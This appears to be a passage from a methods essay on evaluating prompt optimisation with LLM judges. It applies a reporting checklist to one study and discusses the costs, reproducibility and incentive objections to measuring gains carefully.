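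The individual verdicts matter because a summary score can hide how uncertain they are. Arena-Hard turns its judge's five-point preferences into wins and losses, counts a strong preference three times as much as a weak one, and fits a rating to the results. In tests by Feuer and colleagues, judges' ratings of separate qualities left about 55% of the variation in their verdicts unexplained on average before this conversion and almost none after it, so the final ranking looks far more orderly than the verdicts behind it.

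### The list filled in for one study

Lumer and colleagues set out to measure how much of a gain carries over, so their study is a good test of the list. The table covers their first run and the paper's main text.

| Entry | Reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Dated versions of the agent, the optimiser and both OpenAI judges, with the judges' prompts in an appendix | A dated version of Claude Opus 4.8, the held-out judge |
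| Candidates | Seven, with a validation score for each | Nothing |
| Prompts | 24 training, 24 validation and 500 test tasks, with no shared source articles | Nothing |
| Looks at the test | Only after the search had ended | Nothing |
| Gain on the original prompts | 0.202 | Interval |
| Gain on fresh prompts | 0.079 (0.051 to 0.107) | Nothing |
| Gain under a held-out judge | 0.129 on 12 tasks | Interval |
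| Random selection | None | A randomly chosen rewrite, scored on the test tasks |
| Human audit | 48 pairs of claims and sources, labelled by one of the researchers | A blind comparison of reports from the old and new prompts |
| Outputs | Candidate prompts, edits and analysis | The agent's reports and the individual verdicts |

The missing random-selection arm could change how we interpret the gain. On the validation tasks, the original prompt scored 0.672, the six rewrites averaged 0.818 and the winner scored 0.874. Picking a rewrite at random would therefore have gained 0.146 on average, and picking the top scorer added only another 0.056. This comparison is a rough substitute for a random arm, because the optimiser built its later rewrites on earlier ones that had scored well. But it suggests that most of the improvement came from rewriting the prompt rather than from selecting the best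 rewrite. Scoring the other five rewrites on the 500 test tasks would show whether picking the winner helped.

Even a small human audit might have been useful. The new prompt scored higher on 287 of the test tasks, lower on 147 and the same on 66. If people's preferences followed the same pattern, about 85 pairs of reports would be enough to detect an overall preference for the new prompt. The audit would probably need more pairs than that, since many of the score differences may be too small for a reader to notice.

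The researchers could add the missing intervals at almost no cost because they already have the scores.

### Objections

Measuring a gain carefully can take more tokens than the search that produced it. The optimiser used 240 runs of the agent, or about 40 million tokens. Testing the old and new prompts on 500 tasks took 1,000 runs, or about 170 million tokens at the average counts that Lumer and colleagues give for each prompt. A test on 125 tasks would have used about as many tokens as the search, but its interval would have been twice as wide, from roughly 0.02 to 0.14. That is enough to show that the gain was real, but it leaves the surviving share very uncertain.

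For small models, a random-selection arm is cheap. Diddee and Ippolito put the cost of training on all of Alpaca at about $16. If the cost is proportional to the number of examples, training on five random sets the size of the AlpaGasus data would cost about $14 in total. A developer of a very large model can't repeat the training five times, but could run the comparison on a smaller model from the same family. That result would be only a guide, since a selection method that works at one size may not work at another.

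A second objection is that companies update and retire the models used as judges, sometimes without notice, so nobody can repeat the original scoring. Li and colleagues had to replace Gemini 1.5 with Gemini 2.0 partway through their work on preference leakage. If a paper's authors have published the answers, a later researcher can have a new judge score both the baseline and the winner. The new gain won't match the old one exactly, but the comparison will be fair. Chehbouni and colleagues also ask authors who use a proprietary judge whether they offer an open alternative. An open judge stays available, though developers can then tune against it as often as they like.

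Other researchers need the judge's prompt to reproduce a result, but *Insider Knowledge* shows how a developer who has the prompt can exploit it. Dietz adds that system builders can defeat most safeguards, including panels of judges and varied prompts, by copying them. NIST avoids the problem in another programme, AITE, by testing models in a closed environment on data it doesn't release. Outsiders then have to trust the organisers, because they can't inspect the questions for errors.

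As a compromise, the organisers could publish the selection judge's prompt immediately and keep the final test's prompts and rubric secret until the round ends, then release them and write new ones for the next round. If they also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret files at the start, anyone can later confirm that the files didn't change after the results came in.

The hardest objection to answer is that authors have little reason to publish a smaller number. Lumer and colleagues would have reported a gain 2.6 times as large if they had used the validation score. A researcher who reports the gain on fresh prompts can look worse than a rival who has an inferior method and doesn't report it, and voluntary guidance doesn't change that.

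Preregistration would partly help, because authors who name their held-out judge and final test in advance can't quietly drop them if the result is disappointing. The International Network describes preregistration as agreeing on the approach and objectives before collecting data, and considers it best practice for AI evaluations. Reviewers and leaderboard organisers could also require the same entries from every submission, so that honest authors aren't at a disadvantage. Organisers who run the final test themselves, on prompts no developer has seen, don't have to rely on authors to report it.
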